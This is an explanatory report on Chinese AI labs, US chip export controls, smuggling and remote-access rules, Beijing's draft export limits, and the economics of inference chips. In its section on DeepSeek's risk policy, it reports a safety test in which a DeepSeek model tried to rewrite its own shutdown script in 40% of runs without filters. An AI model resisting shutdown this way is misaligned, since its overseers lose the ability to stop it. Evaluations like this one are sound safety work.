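# Chinese frontier AI labs: their own inference chips and Beijing's proposed limits on foreign access to their models

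## Who are China's frontier AI labs, and what does restricting access mean?

China's frontier AI labs are the Chinese companies that train AI models at or near the best capability available. The main ones are DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Baidu. Low prices and improving quality have won their models users around the world since early 2025, according to *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Many of the models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. The labs now face US limits on which chips Chinese companies may buy, and some are designing their own. They also face draft rules from Beijing on which AI technology may leave China.

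### Models, weights and chips

A large language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, consists mostly of numbers called weights or parameters. During training, which takes weeks or months before release, the lab sets these numbers by repeatedly feeding the model enormous quantities of text, checking its predictions and adjusting the weights. Inference is the computation the finished model does to produce an answer. A lab pays for training once per model but for inference every time someone uses it. The weights hold the whole result of training, so someone with a copy can run the model without having paid to train it.

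Both kinds of computation run on accelerators, chips specialised for AI arithmetic. Nvidia's GPUs are the best known, and Huawei's Ascend line is the main Chinese alternative. Accelerators need a fast supply of data, which comes from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips right beside the processor. With too little HBM, the processor sits idle.

MiniMax's M4, released in December 2026, has 2.74 trillion parameters, of which 66 billion are used to process any one token (a word or part of one). At one byte per parameter, the weights would take up about 2.7 terabytes, nearly ten times the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on a top Nvidia GPU. In its launch notes, MiniMax calls HBM capacity a primary constraint on its research, partly because HBM is scarce in China. The model keeps working data on the text it has already processed, and MiniMax's engineers responded to the constraint by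 moving most of that data from HBM to solid-state drives. They run M4 on chips including Huawei's 950DT, which has half the HBM of Nvidia's GB300 and 13% of its computing power.

Designing and making accelerators are separate businesses. Nvidia owns no chip factories. It sends its designs to foundries such as TSMC in Taiwan, which make chips for other companies. A Chinese lab with its own chip design still has to find a foundry that is able, and allowed, to make the chip.

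### The seven labs

DeepSeek is a Hangzhou company led by its founder, Liang Wenfeng. It has raised 105.5 billion yuan (roughly $15 billion) in its second funding round, led by the internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL, according to *梁文锋下山，DeepSeek在找什么？*, a profile of Liang on the Chinese business site 钛媒体. Its flagship model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, is open-weight, and the weights are on Hugging Face under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and resell them. *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026), a magazine analysis of Beijing's draft rules, ranks it among the world's top ten models and gives its size as 1.6 trillion parameters. A smaller and newer model, V4.1-Flash, got an update in October and appears in *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026), a survey of open releases.

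Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud-computing group, makes the Qwen models. It released its current flagship, Qwen4-Max, as a closed model on 16 November 2026, so outsiders can use it only through Alibaba's programming interface and apps (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). Alibaba had published the weights of its previous flagship, Qwen3.8-Max, and it still publishes the weights of smaller models, most recently Qwen4-35B-A3B in early December.

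ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, offers its Doubao models mainly as a closed service, though its researchers have openly released smaller experimental models such as Ouro. The company considered raising its capital spending to $70 billion this year, and its AI division, Seed, plans to make its next model much larger than the current one. *字节Seed首次分享大模型技术思考和路线* (邓 and 张, 2026) describes both plans in its account of a talk that Zhu Wenjia, one of Seed's managers, gave in December.

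Z.ai, a start-up formerly called Zhipu, makes the GLM models, and its latest generation is GLM-5.3. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 in October and plans to list its shares in Hong Kong in early 2027. *MiniMax unveils M4, claiming multimodal frontier-level AI built for constrained hardware* (Paul, 2026), a short item on a software directory, describes GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 as open models.

MiniMax already trades on the Hong Kong exchange. It released M4 as a service on 3 December and plans to publish the weights a few weeks later, according to *新王 MiniMax M4 突袭！3T，谁说国模掉队了？* (2026) on the technology site 爱范儿. Until then, M4 is in practice a closed model.

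Baidu, the search company, keeps the weights of ERNIE 5.0 to itself. The model has more than two trillion parameters, by 荣's account.

Assessments of how close these companies are to the frontier vary by source and test. Zhu said in December that ByteDance was still clearly behind OpenAI and Anthropic, the leading American labs, and MiniMax acknowledges that M4 trails the best closed models from abroad. But in the charts Alibaba published with Qwen4-Max, Kimi K3.1 scores 67.2 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of working at a computer's command line, against 59.6 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Qwen4-Max scores only 48.5 on that test but narrowly beats Opus 5.5 on a coding test, 75.7 to 74.2. Alibaba has a product to sell, but it had little reason to exaggerate the performance of Moonshot's Kimi.

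### Four ways to use a Chinese model from abroad

The simplest way to use a model is through the company's app or website. When someone in Brazil types a question into DeepSeek's chat page, the question goes to the company's servers, which run the model and send back an answer. The user never receives any part of the model.

API access works the same way, except that a program sends the prompts. An API (application programming interface) lets a software developer build a product on the model and pay by the token. MiniMax charges customers abroad $0.80 per million tokens sent to M4 and $3.10 per million tokens the model produces. Alibaba charges $1.50 and $4.50 for Qwen4-Max.

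A company that downloads a model's weights can run the model on its own machines without sending anything to China, and can retrain it for its own purposes. The hardware it needs depends on the model's size. Qwen4-35B-A3B, with 35 billion parameters, fits on a good workstation, but a model with a trillion or more needs a rack of accelerators. Many users therefore leave the hosting to a cloud company, which downloads the weights and sells API access from its own servers. A customer of an American cloud may be using a Chinese model with no Chinese company involved in the transaction.

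The remaining form of access is a licensed copy on servers abroad. A foreign bank or ministry may want a closed model inside its own data centre, or a Chinese provider may want to run its model from a cloud region in Singapore, closer to its customers. The developer installs the weights outside China under a contract, without releasing them to the public. China's commerce ministry calls this "overseas local deployment", and it is the main model-related activity that the October draft would control.

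The ministry's test is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside it, its spokesperson told reporters from the state news agency Xinhua (谢 and 黄, 2026, *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*). When someone abroad uses an app or an API, only questions and answers cross the border, but installing a copy abroad moves the model itself. A Chinese company that puts a restricted model on its own cloud abroad would still be exporting it, although the ministry offers an automatic licence, granted with little or no review, where it considers the risk manageable.

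### What a government can switch off

Apps and APIs run on servers, and a government can order whoever operates them to restrict access. In the clearest recent case, the Trump administration ordered in June 2026 that foreign nationals have no access to Anthropic's most advanced models, Fable and Mythos. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all users worldwide, according to The Straits Times. Washington lifted the controls on Fable after Anthropic added safeguards. A similar order from Beijing would work just as fast on Qwen4-Max, because the model is available only through Alibaba's own services. Some determined users would get around the order through resellers or foreign accounts, but a business could hardly build a product on that kind of access.

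Beijing could make DeepSeek delete its official download page, but it could not delete the copies of published weights already held abroad, and the MIT licence allows their owners to pass them on. The commerce ministry's proposal reflects this limit by exempting technology that is already in the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. A government's real power over open-weight models therefore comes before publication, when it can still demand a review or forbid the release. Blocking a release would hurt users abroad gradually, because they could keep using V4-Pro but would not get its successor, and a model is worth much less after a year.

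A licensed copy falls in between. The government can refuse the export licence before the weights leave the country. Once the copy is running in a foreign data centre, the developer can stop providing updates and support and can sue for breach of contract, but it cannot shut the copy down because it does not control the machines.

Like the government, the labs can restrict access to their models, and they have begun to do so. Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max closed although no rule in force required it to. On 3 December DeepSeek published a risk policy that treats its online service and its open weights as separate releases, each needing its own approval. One reason, as 刘 (2026) explains in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, is that a developer loses much of its control over how people use a model once it releases the weights, which do not include the safety filters on its servers. In tests by Concordia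 AI, a safety organisation, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's filters and 12% of the time with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

Under the policy, DeepSeek compares each new model with the strongest open model and with the leading closed ones, separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation and loss of control. A model that is weaker than the best open model in an area can be released under the standard procedure. One that matches or beats it needs further analysis, risk-reduction measures and the approval of an ethics committee. If a model reaches the level of the leading closed systems in any area, DeepSeek will publish the weights only with documented evidence that it stays safely below the company's red lines. DeepSeek says it remains committed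 to open weights, but its strongest future models could be available to foreigners only through the API, whatever Beijing decides.

Governments of countries where the models are used can also restrict access. Brand and Lambert describe an October order by the US Department of Homeland Security that bars DeepSeek and its models from federal civilian procurement. Such an order restricts buyers without changing the availability of the model weights.

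### Dates, and what is in force

- 7 October 2022: The US rule on advanced chips for China takes effect, a date that Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) sets beside Beijing's own proposal of four years later.
- January 2025: DeepSeek releases R1, the model that made Chinese AI a serious competitor in foreign markets.
- 7 July 2026: News reports describe a DeepSeek project to design its own chip. The same day Reuters reports that Chinese officials have been discussing limits on foreign access with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai.
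- 16 October 2026: China's commerce and science ministries publish a draft revision of the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export, which would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI.

These events differ in legal force. Reuters reported the July talks from unnamed sources, two of whom said officials were still discussing the scope. The October draft is a published proposal that would ban exports of prohibited technologies and require a licence for restricted ones. One measure is already binding and has required exporters since 16 October to register certain transfers of the listed technologies in advance, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

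The draft applies to transfers to any foreign party, so headlines about the West losing Chinese AI are misleading. The ministry says the draft does not target any particular country, region or entity. However, the draft would give easier treatment to some exports among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China promotes, so licences may be easier to get for some destinations. Public consultation closed on 15 November, and no final version had appeared by early December 2026.

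## Which foreign chips can Chinese labs still obtain?

Chinese labs can in principle buy Nvidia's H200, an accelerator that first shipped in 2024, if Washington licenses the sale and Beijing allows the import. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in its third quarter but has since stopped shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), a Bloomberg story. For the newer Blackwell chips, the labs rely on smugglers and on servers they rent in other countries, and in November Washington acted against the rentals too.

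### How the rules measure a chip

The controls date from 7 October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, began to require a licence for any chip sold to China that scored 4,800 or more for computing power and had links to other chips that moved at least 600 gigabytes per second. Link speed matters because training spreads a model over thousands of accelerators that constantly exchange results. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions, so Nvidia slowed its links to 400 gigabytes per second without changing the processor and sold the result in China as the A800. It then did the same to the faster H100, which became the H800. DeepSeek trained V3, the model underneath R1, on 2,048 H800s.

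BIS closed that gap in October 2023 by dropping link speed from the test. (Separate rules cover chip-making equipment and HBM.) Its main measure since then has been total processing performance, or TPP, which the regulations define with a formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate operations the chip can do per second, in trillions. Each operation is a multiplication followed by an addition, the basic arithmetic of a neural network, and the 2 in the formula counts both. Bit length is the size of the numbers the chip is working on. Chips process short numbers faster than long ones, so multiplying by the length roughly evens out the difference.

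BIS will consider applications to sell the H200 to Chinese companies on their merits, but will almost certainly refuse applications for the B200, a Blackwell chip. The current threshold is a total processing performance (TPP) of 21,000. The H200 performs about 990 trillion multiply-accumulate operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800 (2 × 990 × 8). The B200 performs 2,250 trillion, which gives it a TPP of 36,000.

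The 2023 rule set much lower limits. A chip needed a licence if its TPP was at least 4,800, or at least 2,400 with a high enough performance density, meaning TPP per square millimetre of silicon. Below 2,400, it needed one only if its density was at least 3.2. Nvidia responded with the H20, which has a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9. The H20 has only 15% of the H200's computing power, but Nvidia gave it fast memory, which the rule did not restrict, making it much better at running models than at training them.

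### The Diffusion Framework and two reversals

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Framework, which extended chip export licensing to the whole world. It let close allies buy almost freely, capped most other countries at the equivalent of roughly 50,000 H100s each through 2027, and kept China shut out. The framework also put the first US export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models.

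The framework never took practical effect. In May 2025, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it, but did not formally repeal it until 19 November 2026. In the meantime, companies could not be sure which parts still applied, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

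In April 2025 the US government stopped sales to China of the H20, the chip Nvidia had built to comply with US export rules. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge, mostly on stock it could no longer sell. About three months later, the administration told Nvidia it could resume sales (Becher, 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). That August, Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to pay the US government 15% of their revenue from sales of such chips to China.

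Allowing H200 sales was a much bigger concession, because the chip has more than three times the computing power that triggered a ban in 2023. According to a legal briefing on JD Supra, President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, and that AMD could sell its MI325X, in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government.

### What the rules allow now

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January 2026, keeps the licence requirement but replaces the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The MI325X falls just below both limits.

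| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Treatment of a sale to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Case by case |
| Nvidia H200 | about 15,800 | 4,800 | Case by case |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | Case by case |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | Presumed denied |

To get the easier review, the seller has to certify a good deal:

- American customers will not wait longer for their orders, and the sale will not take foundry capacity away from chips meant for them.
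- Total shipments of the model to China and Macau will stay at or below half of what American customers have received.
- An independent laboratory in the United States will test samples from the shipment before it leaves.
- The buyer will screen its own customers and keep unauthorised users from reaching the chips remotely, and the seller will supply a list of remote users in China and seven other places.

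Together with an import duty, the test gives the government a way to collect Trump's fee. Taiwanese factories make these chips, so the chips have to enter the United States for testing before they go to China. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) explains that a proclamation of 14 January put a 25% duty on importing such chips, and that shipments to China directly from third countries remain presumed denied.

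BIS approved many sales on these terms. In November, Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published licence records showing that companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and BIS had approved more than 879,000. The buyers included Alibaba and Tencent, both on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). CNA's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the approvals took six months. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, had pressed his staff to go faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

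Congress may take some of these decisions away from the bureau. In January the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a bill, which has not become law, that would let Congress review chip sales as it reviews arms sales and would ban Blackwell sales to China for at least two years (Bloomberg Government, *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia’s China Win*, 2026).

### Beijing's side of the door

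China began discouraging purchases of Nvidia chips before the H200 was on offer. On 31 July 2025, two weeks after Washington allowed H20 sales to resume, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security "backdoors" in the chip. Nvidia said there were none. In September the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China. This pressure cut H20 sales from $4.6 billion in the quarter to April 2025, before the American ban, to about $50 million in the quarter to October, when Nvidia was again free to ship.

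The H200 met the same resistance. In January 2026 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said that China was "rejecting" it (Roy, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*, 2026). Nvidia had sold none to China by 24 February, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). In July Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached the mainland and Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026).

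In August Beijing approved the first H200 deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, under import licences granted case by case. According to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, the US reportedly allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, and Beijing required most of them to stay outside the mainland. That condition is hard to meet because the American rule gives its easier review only to chips going to users located in China or Macau. Exports to a Chinese company's data centre in Malaysia, for example, still face a presumption of denial. Sending the chips to Hong Kong would satisfy both governments, since US export rules count it as part of China.

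Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of H200s to China in one quarter. If an H200 sells for $25,000 to $30,000, that is 80,000 to 96,000 chips, about a tenth of the number BIS had approved. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said on 17 November that the company was no longer shipping them, and its sales forecast includes none. Harvey Jones, the new chair of its board, said the reason was that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace".

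Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in a May interview that China already has all the chips it needs and that Huawei had just had a record year (Fox Business, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has ‘all the chips they need’*). The remark suits Nvidia's case against the export controls, which Huang has long argued mostly help Huawei. But MiniMax's engineers describe redesigning their model around a shortage of memory, which fits badly with his claim. Beijing may accept that shortage to help its own chip industry, even where the labs would rather not.

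### Stockpiles

American rules do not require Chinese labs to give back chips they bought legally. DeepSeek's parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, bought about 10,000 A100s before the 2022 controls. Labs could then buy A800s and H800s for about a year, and H20s for more than a year after that.

The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips of the Hopper generation, which covers the H100, H800, H20 and H200. It estimated that about 10,000 were H800s and another 10,000 were H100s, with H20s making up much of the rest. Washington never allowed the sale of H100s to China. SemiAnalysis works from contacts in the supply chain, and outsiders cannot check its count.

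Chinese labs' existing stocks of foreign chips are ageing. The A100 dates from 2020 and does about a third as much work as an H100 while using nearly 60% as much electricity. A lab can keep using such chips for inference for years, but they contribute less and less to training new frontier models.

### Smuggling

Smuggled chips usually leave the factory legally. A server maker sells machines to a data centre or trading company outside China, often in Southeast Asia, and someone later in the supply chain sends them to China. In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three men tied to Super Micro Computer, a large American server maker and Nvidia customer, with smuggling worth billions of dollars. One was a co-founder, according to Reuters' *US lawmakers ask whether Nvidia CEO’s smuggling remarks misled regulators* (2026).

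Nvidia denied for years that its chips were being smuggled into China on any significant scale. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave up that position before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, telling the chairman that smugglers were, "regretfully", getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He maintained that Nvidia had followed the export rules and had never knowingly diverted anything. He said the chips went astray further down the chain, with "our customers' customers' customer" (The Korea Times, 2026, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*).

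Much of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate hearing was about one customer, Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rented out Nvidia computing and whose former executive Alice Huang had had a relationship with him. Jensen Huang testified that he learned in 2024 that the US government was investigating whether Megaspeed diverted chips to China. Nvidia tried to inspect the shipments, but Megaspeed did not want it to look in all the boxes, and Nvidia put the company on a no-sell list in June 2025 (MPR News, *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*, 2026). Nvidia says it has found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and the Justice Department is still investigating.

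Testimony of this kind is good evidence that smuggling happens, because Nvidia had every reason to keep denying it, but it doesn't show how large the trade is. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a 2025 Center for a New American Security report by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, used public evidence to estimate that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The range is wide because the evidence is limited. The Financial Times examined sales contracts and company filings, spoke to people involved in the deals, and found that at least $1 billion of banned Nvidia chips had reached China in the three months after the H20 ban of April 2025. The newspaper counted only what it could trace, so the true total is probably higher.

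If smugglers moved about 140,000 chips in 2024, that was more than Nvidia legally sold to China in its one big quarter of H200 sales. Most of the smuggled chips were types that Washington had banned outright.

A Reuters investigation in July 2025 found about a dozen small Chinese firms that repaired banned Nvidia chips, one of them up to 500 a month. According to The Next Web's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says smuggled data centres are a dead end* (2026), Huang told shareholders in June 2026 that data centres built with smuggled chips are a dead end because Nvidia will not support or repair them. His argument has some merit for a cluster of tens of thousands of chips, where parts fail every day.

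### Renting computing abroad

For a Chinese lab that wants the newest chips, renting them abroad has been easier than smuggling and, for most of this period, arguably legal. For example, a company in Malaysia buys Blackwell servers and a lab in Beijing uses them remotely. The legal argument is that the hardware never enters China, because export law developed to control goods that cross borders. At the December hearing, Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, complained of reports that Chinese developers use American chips this way in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix (2026), *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

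ByteDance is the best-documented case of a Chinese company buying computing abroad. In January 2025 the Financial Times, citing people familiar with the company's plans, reported that it had budgeted about $6.8 billion for computing outside China that year and $5.5 billion for AI chips at home. ByteDance said the figures were wrong. Nobody has given an equally specific figure for the whole trade in overseas computing, and BIS gave none when it announced new restrictions, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026).

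The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre to get a licence if they know that it will provide a "significant" volume of computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. The rule applies wherever the data centre is, and it covers running models as well as training them. It took effect on 19 November 2026 as an interim final rule, so it already binds companies while BIS collects comments until 19 January. Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too, unless the customer is American, because BIS thinks those countries carry a high risk of diversion.

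Morrison Foerster interprets "significant" as a total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12 million, added up across linked sites. That is about 760 H200s or 333 B200s. DeepSeek trained V3 in 2024 on 2,048 H800s with a combined TPP of about 32 million, so the threshold is a little over a third of that cluster's total. A lab could still rent enough computing power below the threshold for experiments or a modest service, but not for a frontier training run.

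The rule still allows some access. BIS will review applications case by case, with no presumption of denial. Commercial recommender systems, the software that picks the next video or product, need no licence, and ByteDance and Alibaba both run very large ones. A data centre could find it hard to show which of a customer's jobs are for recommender systems. Operators that already rent to Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions", so much of the existing capacity is probably still in use.

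The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The bureau's head had been hurrying H200 licences through a few months earlier, so this suggests that the White House wanted the rule more than the bureau did.

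### How much computing the labs have

No Chinese lab publishes a full count of its chips, so every comparison with American rivals is an outside estimate, and the most reliable ones are already old. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, 2025) compiled public records of 500 large AI computing clusters. The United States had about 75% of their combined performance and China about 15%. These clusters made up perhaps 10–20% of the world's total, and Chinese operators have reason to keep theirs quiet. The paper also sorted clusters by location, so a Malaysian data centre used mainly by ByteDance would count as Malaysian.

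The consultancy Omdia used disclosed capital spending, server shipments and supply-chain information to estimate that Microsoft bought 485,000 Hopper chips in 2024 and that ByteDance and Tencent bought about 230,000 each. The Chinese totals include H20s, so the gap in computing power was larger than the two-to-one gap in chip numbers. If all of Tencent's chips were H20s, they had the computing power of about 34,000 H100s, and the gap with Microsoft was fourteen to one. The gap was probably closer to fourteen to one than two to one for training, and smaller for inference, where the H20's fast memory matters more.

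By the same conversion, one H200 has the computing power of nearly seven H20s. The 80,000 to 96,000 H200s that Nvidia probably shipped in its third quarter of 2026 therefore had more computing power than all the chips ByteDance and Tencent bought in 2024, if those purchases were mostly H20s. Legal sales then stopped. ByteDance, which considered spending $70 billion this year, can evidently afford more chips than Washington or Beijing will let it buy. American labs have been filling their data centres with Blackwells, each with more than twice the computing power of an H200.

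## Why would an AI lab build a chip for running models?

A lab builds an inference chip to serve its models more cheaply than it could on chips it buys. Accelerators such as Nvidia's have far more computing power than a model can use while it writes an answer, because the chip spends much of that time waiting for memory. A lab can design a chip whose balance of computing power and memory speed better suits its own models, and it keeps the profit that Nvidia or Huawei would have made on the sale. But the design work can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so the lab may need 100,000 chips or more to earn it back. Chinese labs have another reason to build their own, since they cannot count on getting foreign chips at all.

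### Reading the prompt, then writing the answer

A model answers in two phases, called prefill and decode. In prefill, it processes the whole prompt in parallel and produces the first token of the answer. If the prompt includes a 4,000-token contract, the chip works on all 4,000 tokens at once. In decode, the model produces the rest of the answer one token at a time. Each token depends on those before it, so the model has to run in full for every one.

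For every token it processes, a model computes sets of numbers called keys and values, which it uses again when processing later tokens. The serving software stores them in a context cache (or KV cache) so that the model doesn't have to reprocess the whole prompt each time it generates a token. Prefill, which processes the prompt, builds the cache. Decode, which generates the response, reads the cache and adds an entry for each new token. A lab can also keep the cache between requests and reuse it. When DeepSeek served V3 and R1 on Nvidia H800s, 56.3% of incoming prompt tokens were already in its cache, so each chip handled up to 9,213 prompt tokens a second while computing only 4,026.

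Ma and Patterson (2026) explain in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* that arithmetic usually limits prefill and memory limits decode. This is because the chip must fetch the model's weights from HBM, and each fetch serves all 4,000 tokens of the contract during prefill but only one token per conversation during decode.

### The bandwidth arithmetic

Take a dense model, meaning one that uses all its parameters for every token, with 50 billion parameters of one byte each. Every decode step reads 50 GB. Memory that delivers 1.6 TB/s can do that 32 times a second, so a user gets at most 32 tokens a second, however fast the chip's arithmetic is:

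steps per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per step

*From LLM to Silicon* (2026) describes this limit alongside similar ones for arithmetic and the on-chip network. The actual speed is the lowest of the three.

Serving software gets more tokens from each read of the weights by batching, which advances many conversations in the same step. With a batch of 64, one pass over the weights produces 64 tokens, so the total ceiling rises to 2,048 tokens a second, while each user's ceiling stays at 32.

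Each parameter takes a multiplication and an addition, so one token takes about 100 billion operations. Huawei's Ascend 910B3 has 1.6 TB/s of memory bandwidth and performs 313 trillion 16-bit operations a second, according to *AscSpMM* (2026). Generating text for one conversation would use 1% of that arithmetic capacity, a batch of 64 would use about 65%, and 98 conversations would use all of it. Prefill is limited by arithmetic instead. The 4,000-token contract needs 400 trillion operations, which take the 910B3 about 1.3 seconds, while reading the weights once takes 0.03 seconds, so faster memory would hardly help.

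The same sums, done for 8-bit arithmetic, show how differently designers have balanced their chips:

| Chip | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Decode steps per second | Batch size at which arithmetic runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 4.0 | 80 | 37 |
| Nvidia H200 | 4.8 | 96 | about 205 |
| Huawei 950PR | 1.6 | 32 | about 310 |
| Huawei 950DT | 4.0 | 80 | 125 |

The H20 can give each user 83% of the H200's speed, despite its much weaker arithmetic. Huawei made the opposite trade on the 950PR, favoring arithmetic over memory speed, and sells it for prefill and recommender systems. The 950DT uses the same compute die with faster memory, and Huawei sells it for decode and training. In the keynote *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, Huawei's Eric Xu (2025) justified the split by saying that prefill and decode have different needs. The 950PR has 128 GB of memory and the 950DT has 144 GB,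 according to the research group Epoch AI. Real products can fall short of such specifications. TrendForce, a market-research firm, relays a report that the first card built on the 950PR has 1.4 TB/s of memory bandwidth, which would allow 28 steps a second.

Decode, the stage in which a model generates its output, depends more on memory bandwidth than on arithmetic speed, but general-purpose chips have improved faster at arithmetic. Ma and Patterson calculate that the 64-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while memory bandwidth rose 17-fold. A chip built for decode could therefore do less arithmetic and cost less.

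### What the context cache and mixture-of-experts models change

The context cache takes up memory, and decode has to read it along with the weights. If the 50 GB model runs on a chip with 64 GB, 14 GB is left for everything else. Qwen2.5-72B, a dense Alibaba model of roughly this size, stores 328 KB per token of context. At that size, a 4,000-token conversation takes 1.3 GB, so only ten fit at once, not the batch of 64. Reading ten caches as well as the weights, the chip manages about 25 steps a second, or 250 tokens a second in total.

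DeepSeek addressed this problem by changing the model. Its engineers' paper, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), describes multi-head latent attention, which compresses the keys and values into one smaller vector that the model learns to produce during training. V3 needs only 70 KB per token. In the example, the same chip would fit 49 conversations and produce about 1,200 tokens a second, nearly five times as many as before.

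V3 is also a mixture-of-experts model, which divides much of each layer into many small networks, called experts, and uses a few of them for each token. It has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token. Zhao and colleagues estimate that training V3 takes about 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Llama 3.1 405B, a smaller Meta model that uses all its parameters for every token.

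The memory saving is much smaller. The chips still have to hold all 671 billion parameters, because any token may use any expert. Batching also works less well. V3 picks 8 of 256 experts in each layer for each token, so if the picks were random, a step serving 64 conversations would use about 87% of the experts. Operators therefore spread the experts over many chips, so that each chip holds one or two and receives tokens for them from hundreds of conversations.

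The tokens then have to travel between chips. Zhao and colleagues worked out what that costs on links of 50 GB/s, with 32 tokens on each chip, nine experts per token, about 7,000 values per token, and three bytes per value for the trip there and back:

3 × 32 × 9 × 7,000 bytes ÷ 50 GB/s ≈ 121 microseconds

V3 has 61 layers, and DeepSeek interleaves two half-batches, which doubles the time per layer. Communication alone takes 14.76 milliseconds per token, which caps each user at 67 tokens a second. The theoretical cap would be about 1,200 on the 900 GB/s links inside one of Nvidia's large racks. An inference chip for models of this kind needs fast links as well as fast memory.

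### Why inference is easier to move than training

Training runs text forward through the model, then works backwards through every layer to adjust the weights. The chips have to exchange results at every step, so one slow or faulty chip holds up thousands of others. A small numerical error can also spoil a run without anyone noticing. Labs therefore value Nvidia's mature software, CUDA, as much as its chips.

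Inference needs only the forward half of the training computation, and the weights never change. It also runs on smaller groups of chips, and when one group crashes, the operator loses some requests and restarts the group. Engineers can tune a fixed model by hand. In DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), most layers run on 15 kernels (small programs that execute on the chip) during prefill and 11 during decode, so a team moving that model to a new chip has few programs to rewrite.

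Large mixture-of-experts models narrow the gap between training and inference. Ma and Patterson point out that inference used to fit on one chip, while today's models need many chips that exchange small messages so often that delays on the links matter more than their capacity. Huawei recommends the same chip, the 950DT, for both decode and training. Some training has also moved to Chinese hardware. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes post-training, or further training, of the already trained DeepSeek-V4 models on a large Ascend machine.

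### DeepSeek-R1 on Huawei's CloudMatrix384

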